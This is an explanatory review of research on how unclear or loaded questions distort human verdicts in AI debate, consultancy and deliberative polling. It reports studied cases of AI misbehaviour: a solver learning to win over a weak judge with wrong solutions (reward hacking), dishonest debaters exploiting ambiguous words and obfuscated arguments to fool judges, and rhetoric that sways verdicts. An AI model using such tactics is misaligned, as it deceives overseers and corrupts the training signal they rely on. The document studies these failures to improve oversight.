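# How unclear questions distort human verdicts in AI debate, consultancy and deliberative polling

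## What are human judges asked to do, and how can a question be unclear?

In AI debate, consultancy and deliberative polling, people hear arguments about a question and then give a verdict. In debate and consultancy, the person who gives the verdict is called the judge and knows less about the matter than the experts who argue, which in the intended use are AI systems. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of citizens reads about an issue, discusses it, questions specialists and votes. Debate and consultancy belong to research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Deliberative polling is older and comes from political science, but AI companies now use it to learn how the public wants their products to behave. A verdict from any of these procedures is of little use if the people who gave it understood the question differently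 from the experts who addressed them.

### Why ask someone who cannot check the answer?

People can demonstrate some tasks to a machine, such as picking up a block. They cannot perform others, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. Some answers, though, have flaws too subtle for a person to spot. For these, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having a second AI find the flaws. Their central claim is that in such a contest "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A novice at the board game Go cannot pick good moves, but can count the score when two strong players have finished. OpenAI's web article on the same proposal, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares debate to a jury listening to expert witnesses.

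The running example is where to go on vacation. One agent answers Alaska, the other Bali, and the judge leans toward Bali because it is warmer. The first agent then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, which the judge had forgotten. The second replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to rule on the point where the agents end up disagreeing, without surveying every consideration about both places. If both agents are good at predicting which lines of argument win, the line they choose is evidence about the lines they didn't pursue.

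Irving and colleagues also modeled the idea mathematically, replacing the human judge with a fast algorithm H that takes in a statement and outputs true or false. When one AI offers an answer x to a question q and H checks it, the pair can settle questions of the form "there is an x for which H(q, x) is true", the class that computer scientists call NP. With an opponent who may reply y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), so the first agent wins only if H outputs true for every possible reply. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles anything in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy. The proof also assumes that q is one fixed string with one truth value, the same for both agents and for H, so it doesn't cover a judge who takes an unclear question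 to mean something else.

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that experiments should test whether people are good enough judges. They expected debate to amplify a judge's good or bad tendencies. A judge willing to give up a bias once someone points it out would do better with debaters than alone, but a judge who enjoys having the bias confirmed would reward the debater who plays to it. They did not know which kind of judge ordinary people are. Because the AI systems of 2019 could not hold such debates, Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters as well.

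In one of Irving and Askell's own informal trials, two experts debated whether the complexity classes P and BPP are probably equal, which amounts to asking whether a fast algorithm can solve more problems if it may flip coins. The judge, a layperson who was present throughout, misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, and so never corrected what Irving and Askell call an easy misunderstanding. This is a single anecdote, but it shows a failure that better arguments from the honest debater would not have fixed.

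### What the verdict is for

In the original debate proposal, human verdicts serve as the training signal, and each agent learns to raise its chance of winning. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate. To save human time, Irving and colleagues suggested training another model to predict the verdicts. If many judges misread a question in the same way, that model would presumably learn the misreading too.

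In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a large model this way, though on mathematics and with a weaker AI as judge. One copy of the model wrote a solution, another attacked it, and the judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was its share of the votes, and the critic received the rest. When Kenton and colleagues left out the critic, the solver learned to win over the judge with wrong solutions. With the critic, the judge's votes stayed informative and accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% rather than 72.6%. The result establishes that a model in training will find and use whatever errors its judge makes, so a systematic misreading would be worse than an occasional one.

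Judges may also be asked to decide a particular matter. One sample question in the 2018 paper is "Should we interview Eve?", which comes with a résumé and links to past work. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that many tasks have descriptions too subjective or fuzzy to check automatically, so they need some human judgment.

Deliberative polls produce guidance from the public. In November 2025 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab had 503 people in the United States and India deliberate online about AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* lists the companies involved as Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Participants were cautious about agents in medicine and finance, and more open to them if the user had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* states that the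 purpose is to help companies understand what people expect of the technology. A month earlier, in the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered the proposals in Colorado's AI act.

### One session of each

In the debate experiment reported in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge reads a question about a science-fiction story that he or she has not seen, along with two answers, one of them right, and gives a probability for each. Two debaters, who have the whole story, are randomly assigned to opposite answers. Each writes an opening statement of up to 750 characters, a third of which may be verified quotation, without seeing the other's. The judge and the debaters then take turns. On each turn the judge can ask questions, explain how the dispute looks so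 far and revise the probabilities, and must then either stop or continue for another round. The judge's score is log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability on the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Moving from 80% to 90% on the right answer adds about 0.17, which is more than the deduction for three more rounds. Because a clarifying question brings a deduction, a judge who feels sure of having understood has a reason not to ask it.

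In a consultancy session, the judge questions a single expert, the consultant, and decides when to stop and rule. Michael and colleagues assigned the consultant the right answer half of the time and allowed twice the space of a debater, so that a round held as much argument as a round of debate. Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies. Consultancy represents the worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people rate a model's answers and may be unable to tell a true answer from a fluent false one. In open consultancy, the expert chooses which answer to defend. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this with AI judges, who believed consultants that had chosen the wrong answer as readily as those that had chosen the right one.

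*What is Deliberative Polling®?*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a method that the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988. The organisers first survey a random sample of the public, then invite the sample to a weekend of discussion and send out balanced briefing materials. Participants talk in small groups under trained moderators and draw up questions, which competing experts and politicians answer in front of everyone. At the end, participants answer the original survey again, and the organisers take the change in their answers to show what the public would conclude if it had the chance to think the matter over. There may also be a survey in between. Fishkin and Luskin describe a Europe-wide poll with three questionnaires, including one on arrival that had added questions. Deliberative polling is different from OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", a training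 technique in which a model reasons over written rules before it answers.

### Four places where a question enters

The organisers put the opening question to the experts, often with the permitted answers attached. The question's wording can cause problems even when both experts are competent. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) worried that two AI debaters defending opposite statements would exploit the looseness of language, drift toward a shared position and say the same thing in different words. They therefore required each debater to keep to one general stance throughout.

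After the P and BPP failure, Irving and Askell let the judge interrupt the experts with questions. In a later debate, on how fast quantum computers can solve a certain logic problem, the judge asked whether the algorithm had to be fast for every instance or only on average. The judge learned that it had to be fast for every instance, a requirement the opening question had left out.

Experts may also question each other. Some debate rules allow cross-examination, in which one side asks an earlier copy of the other what it meant.

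The last part is the ballot, the wording that the judge or citizen responds to. In most debates it repeats the opening question, but Carro and colleagues had some judges read a debate about one claim and then rule on a related claim that the debaters had never discussed. In a deliberative poll the ballot is a questionnaire that the organisers wrote before any discussion began, and if its items are unclear, so is the verdict. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that in a 2011 poll in South Korea, agreement that unification was "unnecessary" rose from 72% to 91%, while agreement that it would benefit the country rose from 48% to 73%. Most likely, someone wrote "unnecessary" instead of "necessary" at some point between the ballot and the web page. But the figures aren't enough to confirm this, and the two words give opposite accounts of what the participants concluded.

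### Kinds of unclear question

An ambiguous question has words that allow two or more readings with different right answers. "Are you free next Friday?", said on a Wednesday, could mean the Friday two days away or the one nine days away. An underspecified question has clear words but leaves out a detail that the answer depends on. "How long is the drive to the airport?" has one answer at dawn and another at rush hour. The vacation question is underspecified because it leaves out the date. In one version of the debate, an agent defends Alaska as pleasantly warm in summer, and the other replies that it is January. The second agent supplied the date because doing so helped it win. A debater who benefits from a missing detail has no such motive to supply it, so the opponent or the judge has to notice the omission.

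A question has a false presupposition when it assumes something untrue. "When does the last bus leave on Sunday?" has no direct answer in a town without Sunday buses. This fault is especially harmful in a protocol with two fixed answers, because a judge who must choose between ten o'clock and eleven will be wrong either way. In the 2018 proposal, debaters could choose their own answers, even the same one, and Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward an agent who showed that a question could not be resolved. Experiments that assign each debater an answer remove that option to keep the measurement clean.

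A leading or loaded question may have a right answer, but its wording pushes people toward a particular one. A leading question signals the answer that the asker expects or prefers, as in "You locked the door, didn't you?" A loaded question contains a contested assumption or judgment, as in "Should the council stop wasting money on the new library?", which presupposes that the spending is wasteful. A 2007 deliberative poll in Sofia used such wording when it asked people whether Roma neighbourhoods "breed crime and disease that affect everyone". Agreement rose from 60% to 69% after deliberation, but it is hard to tell how much of that agreement reflects views about conditions in the neighbourhoods and how much reflects the word "breed".

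People can misread a clearly worded question, as when a pupil overlooks the "not" in "Which of these is not a mammal?" Misreading can be hard to tell from ambiguity afterwards, because a judge who made a mistake will often say that the question was unclear.

### Two yardsticks

When a question has a known right answer, researchers measure accuracy, the share of verdicts that match it. Carro and colleagues asked people about little-known technologies, choosing participants so that about half began with a mistaken general belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read an AI debate. Among those in a consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The answer key reflects the experimenter's reading of the question, so if the wording is unclear, a judge who sensibly reads it another way is marked wrong, and accuracy doesn't distinguish that judge from one fooled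 by a liar.

Many of the questions people most want help with have no answer key. Debate experiments have mostly avoided them, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) calls for tests on subjective and moral questions as well. On such questions, researchers can measure whether verdicts shift between wordings that ought to be equivalent. Irving and Askell modeled this approach on a hiring study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out about 5,000 résumés under randomly chosen names, some typical of white and some of African American applicants. Nobody knew which applicants deserved a call, but the names affected who got one, and most people would agree that they shouldn't. Framing experiments, in which researchers describe the same choice in two ways, use the same logic.

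Verdicts can shift without a change in average accuracy, even where the truth is known. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories and changed only the rhetoric, for instance by adding jargon or length. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points toward the side whose rhetoric had been changed (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Because that side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, the shifts could have left average accuracy level. The figure probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, since Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the change had already swayed at least one AI judge.

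A shift between wordings counts as distortion only if the wordings are equivalent, and people can dispute that. A verdict that stays the same doesn't prove much either, since a sample may make the same mistake under both wordings. Deliberative polls are harder still to assess because opinions are supposed to change. A control group that skips the deliberation, like the one in the Colorado study, helps show what the deliberation did. But if both groups answer the same slanted question, comparing them won't reveal the slant, and detecting it requires a second version of the ballot. No published debate experiment appears to have randomly assigned human judges to clear or unclear versions of the same question.

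## How can a debater exploit a word with two meanings?

In the second half of 2019, researchers at OpenAI had people debate physics puzzles in front of judges who knew little physics. They wanted rules that would let a layperson reliably reward the expert who was right. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes how dishonest debaters kept evading refutation by changing what their words meant. The researchers never varied a question's wording on purpose, so their evidence is what they saw in their own debates and an argument about why it happened.

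### The physics debates

In each debate, one expert defended the right answer and stayed honest throughout. The other defended a clearly worse answer and could say anything that might win. The puzzles came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that take careful thought but little calculation. In one of them, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the judge has to say whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. (It stays the same. The cube displaces its own weight of water, and it melts into that same weight of water.)

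At first the debaters took turns writing free text, up to 350 characters at a time. The team planned to collect many verdicts from online crowd workers and compare them with the answers people gave unaided, or after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. The workers rushed, and the team then brought in smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. Their verdicts still weren't reliable, so the researchers dropped the statistical comparison and aimed instead for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide. They reasoned that honesty should have a large, systematic advantage, and that narrowly beating a baseline wouldn't show this.

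In free-text debates, honest debaters often failed to show the judge exactly where the other argument went wrong. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions and repeated the most appealing part of their case, and judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, with varying density. The dishonest debater tried to avoid the question by pretending not to understand it. They asked what "the density varying" meant and added a new question for the honest side. A judge would have trouble telling this from a careful expert's request for clarification.

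Some of the puzzles were themselves unclear. The researchers wanted questions with one right answer for anyone who understood them. Several candidates seemed to qualify on a careful reading, but when someone seriously tried to defend a wrong answer, the researchers noticed that the puzzle was underspecified and that a different answer was fairly reasonable.

To stop the evasion, the team gave debates a structure. Each debater supported an answer with two to four claims, in 250 characters total, and the opponent raised objections. The debater could concede an objection or challenge it. The next round dealt with only one of the challenged objections, and the team let the dishonest debater choose which, so that the rules would have to work in the worst case. After a few rounds the judge ruled on one narrow claim, and whoever won that claim won the debate. The structure made it harder to change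 the subject, but it made ambiguity worse, because a short claim taken out of a longer argument loses the context that made its meaning clear.

### One claim, two readings

Suppose that a dishonest debater wants the judge to accept a false conclusion, Y, and argues like this:

1. X is true.
2. If X is true, then Y is true.
3. Therefore Y is true.

Suppose a dishonest debater argues that X is true (step 1) and that X implies Y (step 2), where X is a phrase with two readings. Read as X₁, it is true but doesn't imply Y. Read as X₂, it implies Y but is false. If the honest debater attacks step 1, the dishonest debater replies that X meant X₁. If the honest debater attacks step 2, the dishonest debater replies that X meant X₂. The next round deals with only one of the steps, so the judge hears a correct defence of that step. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in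 which a speaker makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under attack.

The main example is an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The air escapes, and the dishonest debater argues that the iceberg now sinks lower, so its displacement increases and water spills over the side. To find the mistake, suppose that 90 litres of the iceberg lie below the waterline, 70 of them ice and 20 of them air. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, so the iceberg weighs 90 kilograms, practically all of it ice. When the air leaves, water fills the hollow and the ice sinks. It stops sinking when 90 litres of ice are under water, because it still weighs 90 kilograms.

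| "The iceberg's displacement" means | Did it increase? | Would an increase make the tub overflow? |
|---|---|---|
| the underwater volume of the ice alone | Yes, from 70 to 90 litres | No, the ice may only be replacing air |
| the underwater volume of ice and air together | No, it was 90 litres and still is | Yes |

The water level has not moved and nothing spills. But if an honest debater denies that the displacement increased, the opponent will reply that the word referred to the ice, which does displace more than before. If the honest debater instead denies that the water spills over, the opponent will reply that the word covered the whole object, and the tub would overflow if the whole object displaced more water.

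Barnes and colleagues found further readings of the same phrase. The displacement "due to" the iceberg could be the space the ice takes up under water, or the water its weight pushes aside. "Weight" could mean mass times gravity, or the slightly smaller downward force left after the surrounding air has buoyed the iceberg up. The iceberg also displaces air. Any of these differences can decide whether a sentence about displacement is true, and an advanced AI system might have to explain harder ideas than volume and displacement.

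In a shorter example, the dishonest debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to the numbers up to 10, which include four primes (2, 3, 5 and 7). The dishonest debater claims five, with three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the two are 5 and 7, but the debater has already counted 5 among the first three. If "between" excludes 5, the only prime left is 7.

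### Why the judge can't simply punish vagueness

A rule that whoever makes an ambiguous claim loses would punish honest debaters too. Someone who truthfully writes that "the iceberg's displacement stays the same" is using the same phrase that the dishonest debater exploits. Nobody can define every term in 250 characters for a judge who has never met the concepts. The rule would therefore hurt whichever debater the opponent accused first, and would do little to show which of them was right.

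The honest debater can ask what the other one meant, which may be enough if there are only two possible readings. It isn't enough when spelling out the meaning takes more text than the judge has time to read, because some ambiguity then remains after every clarification, and the dishonest debater can still choose between the readings that are left. The honest debater can also explain to the judge that the opponent earlier needed the total displacement to rise, and now defends only a rise in the displacement of the ice. But the judge then has to compare two rounds of the debate while learning some physics, and Barnes and colleagues found that explaining the switch didn't work reliably. Researchers have since tried other ways to keep debaters from drifting. Carro and colleagues bound each debater to a single line of reasoning, and *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*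 (2026) has the experts work through their disagreement together.

### Questioning an earlier copy

The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater asks a question of up to 200 characters about something the opponent wrote earlier. A copy of the opponent, as it was just after writing that text, answers in the current opponent's place. The copy doesn't know which step of the argument will come under attack, so it can't choose the meaning that best defends that step. The questioner may ask several times, perhaps ten, and choose which reply to show the judge. Since the questioning happens outside the main debate, it takes up little of the judge's time. The judge is also told to assume that one debater never lies or misleads, so a clear contradiction between two answers should settle the debate.

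In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers ice and air or only ice. If the copy answers "only ice", the honest debater attacks the last step, because more ice under water doesn't imply more total displacement. If the copy answers "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increased, because the air escaped rather than sinking lower. If the copy refuses to answer or objects to both options, the honest debater rephrases the question and, if that fails, shows the judge the evasion. Barnes and colleagues only hope that this last approach works. They reason that a debater who won't commit to a claim can't build on it, but they acknowledge that a mix of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the rule.

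In the example about primes, the honest debater asked for a definition of "between 5 and 10" using the signs <, > and =. The dishonest debater answered that it meant greater than 5 and at most 10. The judge then had to decide whether that range contains two primes or one.

An AI debater is easy to copy because, as *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) notes, one can run the same language model again with messages from the debate deleted from its input. Nobody can copy a person, so the OpenAI team invented substitutes. One lets a debater who gets an unexpected answer take the debate back to the round where the disputed text appeared. The opponent commits to an answer there, and the two replay the debate from that point. This requires good faith, since a losing debater could go back repeatedly.

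The other substitute uses teams of two, with one member of each team out of the room. If Ann suspects that Ben has adjusted an answer to suit the later debate, Ben's partner comes in, reads only as far as the disputed text and answers the same question. Ann's partner then sees both answers and tries to tell which came from Ben's partner. A correct guess wins the debate for Ann's team, because it suggests that Ben's answer had shifted. The researchers had not tried this when the report appeared, and a commenter pointed out that a blind guess succeeds half of the time, so a team that expects to lose should always demand the test. By the end of 2020 the researchers had described a simpler version, in which the partner answers the cross-examination questions directly. This gives debaters a reason to leave their partners clear notes on what they mean.

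### From PSPACE to NEXP

According to Barnes and colleagues, cross-examination also expands what perfect debaters can settle in the mathematical model of debate, from PSPACE (the class in the proof by Irving and colleagues) to NEXP. A "yes" answer to a NEXP problem has a proof whose steps are each easy to check, but the whole proof may be exponentially long, far too long for any judge to read.

To see where the extra power comes from, suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a computation with 2ⁿ steps. The honest debater can search for the error by repeated halving. The opponent states what the computer's memory contained at the midpoint, the honest debater picks the half that contains the mistake, and they repeat this on that half. After n halvings, one step is left. This works if the memory's contents are small enough to state in the debate. If they are too large, the dishonest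 debater can give only a loose description of the midpoint. Some readings of that description fit what came before and others fit what came after, but none fits both. This is the iceberg trick with exponentially many readings instead of two.

A copy of the dishonest debater from the start of the debate must give some answer about any bit of memory at any moment. In the model, each debater knows everything the other knows, so the honest debater can predict those answers and search for the faulty step as though the opponent had written out the entire computation in advance. The faulty step involves only a few bits, which the judge can read. If the opponent now changes one of them, the copy's answer exposes the change. If the copy answers at random, asking it the same question several times exposes that too.

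The proof applies to debaters with unlimited computing power. For debates between people, the only evidence is the team's own experience. Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples. They tested their rules mostly within the team, made no controlled comparison of debates with and without cross-examination, and gave no success rates to compare with the 90% target. They also worried about training AI systems this way. A dishonest debater would benefit from being unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own earlier copies, even though all of them are the same model. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two pairs of identical players, where partners lose unless they make the same move but cannot secretly agree on one. They thought this game had no stable solution.

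### Which answer is better?

Cross-examination can establish what a debater meant, but not what the person who posed the opening question meant, because there is no copy of that person to examine. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano described adding a "question-definer" for puzzles whose wording left even the debaters unsure of the right answer. This person knew no more physics than the judge and answered debaters' questions about what the puzzle meant. The question-definer saw other puzzles from the same book, to learn which simplifications were usual, but did not see the debate or the solution.

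Barnes and Christiano regarded disputes about the puzzle's wording as mostly an artefact of the experiment and wanted to remove them. That makes sense in a test of whether debate can convey physics, but in actual use people will also ask AI systems unclear questions, and somebody will have to say what those questions mean. In the discussion under the earlier report, one of the researchers thought the person asking would have to do this, but wasn't sure whether a question's meaning could include things that person didn't know at the time. A reader raised the question "Are viruses alive?", which has no right answer until someone decides what "alive" means, and suggested letting such debates end in a tie.

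The rules in the December report also changed what the judge decides. In the earlier debates the judge decided whether a claim was true, which doesn't work for every claim. Barnes and Christiano give the example of "The King of France is bald", which seems neither true nor false because it wrongly presupposes that France has a king. Under the new rules, debaters propose questions with answers, each may offer a competing answer to the opponent's questions, and the judge decides which answer is better. If the question is whether the King of France is bald, a debater can answer that France has no king, and the judge can prefer this to both "yes" and "no". But debaters can do this only for the smaller questions that come up during the debate, because the experimenters still assigned the answers to the opening puzzle.

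When the answers are probabilities, asking which one is better rewards overconfidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who says 99.99% will look better than an honest one 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored such answers with a rule that penalises overconfidence enough to make the honest figure the best choice.

Their other change let debaters dispute the framing of an argument. A dishonest debater can make several true claims that together suggest something false. For example, the iceberg does sink lower when the air escapes, and more of its ice is then under water, but the tub doesn't overflow. Under the earlier rules, the honest debater had to pick one of these claims to attack, and would lose whichever one they chose. The new rules added a question to every round: given everything in this round, which answer to the main question is better? The honest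 debater can take that question into the next round and argue that the true claims don't support the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano present both changes as fixes for problems that came up in their debates, and give no figures on how well the changes worked.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Even with these repairs, dishonest debaters could still win without exploiting any ambiguity. Barnes ran into an early case while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. Barnes was confident that without friction they had to squirt equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual-motion machine. But the dishonest side could argue for the opposite conclusion from Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. Playing the honest side, Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

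In what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the argument is long and neither can find the faulty step. To make one, a debater takes a false conclusion F and a statement A that neither debater can settle, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". If A is false, the first claim is wrong, and if A is true, the second is wrong. Exactly one of the two claims is therefore wrong, but nobody knows which. Splitting each claim in the same way gives four claims with one error among them, then eight. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find nothing wrong with it.

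Cross-examination doesn't help here, because the dishonest debater means the same thing throughout and an earlier copy of it doesn't know where the mistake is either. The judge also can't dismiss every long argument that depends on all its steps, because honest arguments often look like that too. Barnes and Christiano drew up honest arguments for two of their puzzles, and one already had about thirty steps with less than half of it written out. A judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a final step, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable.

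The researchers thought they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics puzzle they had studied. They had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws, so the tactic may be weaker than they thought. They still concluded that the earlier hope had been too optimistic. If debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only arguments that the debaters could have written out and checked in full, or that would still hold despite many errors. The extension to NEXP had assumed that debaters could find a flaw in an argument of any length. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists a protocol without this weakness among the things a safety case for a debate-trained system would need.

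### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) proposed rules under which the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. In the last round, the human judge rules on a claim directly. If the prover named the direction of the estimator's error correctly, it earns a reward proportional to the size of that error.

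Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover does this again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw, because under these rules the estimator wins when neither side can find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can keep the prover's advantage small in this way, on average over many questions, with computing power comparable to the prover's.

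An estimator can also cast doubt on a correct argument by giving many of its steps a slightly low probability, so an honest prover can be sure of winning only with a *stable* argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × ε of changing. For example, if two thirds of studies support a drug, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the claim that most studies support it, which gives ρ = 4. In a proof with 1,000 steps that must all be right, one error is enough to overturn the conclusion, so ρ = 1,000. The theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is 1/256 for the claim about the drug and one in a trillion for the proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their rules will reject some correct arguments, and consider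 this the safer mistake. The July 2026 version of their paper corrects an error in the original definition of stability that had undermined the main theorem.

Barnes admired the mathematics but wrote, in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), that the protocol doesn't solve the physics examples in the 2020 report. Barnes did think it plausible that the honest debaters in those experiments could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that such arguments exist when a claim has enough independent evidence behind it. They did not show how often people can find such evidence or recognise that it is independent, and nobody else has either.

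A later protocol, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, handles the same class of problems with simpler rules. The opponent can win by showing that an argument is too sensitive to small errors. For example, if 50 out of 99 papers supposedly support a claim, one mistake would reverse the majority. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim to pursue. If the prover falsely says that two thirds of the papers support its claim, it must have miscounted at least a quarter of those papers, and checking ten of them at random would miss every error only about 6% of the time. The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. The paper also contains a proof that no protocol can do fundamentally better on these problems if it learns about human judgment only by putting questions to the judge.

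Early results for prover-estimator debate are poor. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models, with one to eight billion parameters, to play both roles on questions about long texts. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% in the smallest model, and the prover barely changed its behaviour. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the original claim. Guan and Hou don't regard this as a refutation of the theory. The models failed to learn the basic game, so the experiment didn't test whether the rules stop obfuscation. It also used other AI models in place of the human judge.

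These proofs, like the original one from 2018, assume that the judge and the debaters read every question the same way. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary asked what would happen if people had a systematic bias, such as always rating claims with a negative tone as improbable. The prover writes the subclaims and chooses among them, so it could steer the debate to exploit the bias. Irving agreed that this was a big issue and said such a bias could make the whole method unsafe, however well the debaters played.

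## How many wrong verdicts came from the question itself?

The experiment that Michael and colleagues ran at New York University in 2023 provides the closest thing to a count of how often an unclear or misread question leads to a wrong verdict. They reviewed every session between people in which the judge chose the wrong answer, and tagged what had gone wrong. A few of the tags are for errors caused by the question or by the judge's reading of it.

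### Debates about stories the judge had not read

Nineteen university employees served as both experts and judges: twelve undergraduates from the debate team, six of the researchers and a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument. The stories were about 28,000 characters long, and because they were fiction, judges could not rely on what they already knew. In 91% of the debates, the judge's first estimate was between 45% and 55%.

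Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two protocols were equally good, a gap that large would appear about one time in 25. The group of participants had partly changed by the time the consultancies began in June, and the gap is only just significant (p = 0.049) after allowing for differences between judges. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4 for consultancies. Most of the wrong verdicts in consultancy came from sessions with dishonest consultants, who fooled the judge 40% of the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) also found judges less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026).

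When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Michael and colleagues tagged errors only in the sessions with human experts, so the tags don't show how AI debaters handle a bad question.

Earlier experiments on the same set of questions had found no benefit from hearing both sides. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave online workers 90 seconds to look at the story. Well-chosen quotations made the workers more accurate, but arguments for the two answers added nothing. The same group's *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of rebuttals, and judges were right 72% of the time with the arguments and 75% without them. Michael and colleagues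 suspect that judges who could skim the story paid little attention to the arguments.

### Forty-nine wrong verdicts

Michael and colleagues report each tag as a percentage of wrong verdicts. The percentages fit totals of 24 wrong debates and 25 wrong consultancies, which give the following counts.

| What went wrong | Wrong debates (of 24) | Wrong consultancies (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad question: it has a false presupposition, or the marked answer is plainly wrong | 3 (13%) | 1 (4%) |
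| Judge misread or misinterpreted the question | 4 (17%) | 1 (4%) |
| Question hinges on slight differences in meaning | 2 (8%) | 0 |
| Right answer requires large guesses beyond the text | 1 (4%) | 2 (8%) |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 9 (38%) | 5 (20%) |
| Dishonest side played to the judge's false intuition | 7 (29%) | 6 (24%) |
| Judge stopped after one round | 6 (25%) | 2 (8%) |
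| Judge stopped right after changing sides | 2 (8%) | 1 (4%) |
| Judge went by superficial behaviour | 3 (13%) | 2 (8%) |
| Rhetoric and style won the judge over | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | does not apply | 13 (52%) |
| Honest side left out important evidence | 11 (46%) | 5 (20%) |
| Honest side said something false, and it came out | 2 (8%) | 1 (4%) |
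| Honest side did not respond to the opponent | 5 (21%) | 0 |
| Session was hard to follow | 1 (4%) | 1 (4%) |

One session can have several tags, and the 24 debates with wrong verdicts have 58 between them, so the percentages in the first three rows can't simply be added. Between four and nine of those debates (17% to 38%) had at least one of the three problems. The number is four if the same debates account for all three rows, and nine if no debate has more than one of the three tags. For consultancies, it is one or two sessions out of 25.

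A debate about the story "Jupiter's Joke" shows why it is hard to identify a single cause. The question was what the title meant. The text broke off before the story ended, and one debater warned that both sides would have to guess. The honest debater wrongly said that some stolen emeralds were on Jupiter, when they were on Mars, and then admitted the mistake. The judge thought neither side had shown there was any joke, treated the mistake as a lie and voted for the other answer. The vague question gave the judge little basis for a decision, which is probably why the mistake about the emeralds affected the verdict so much.

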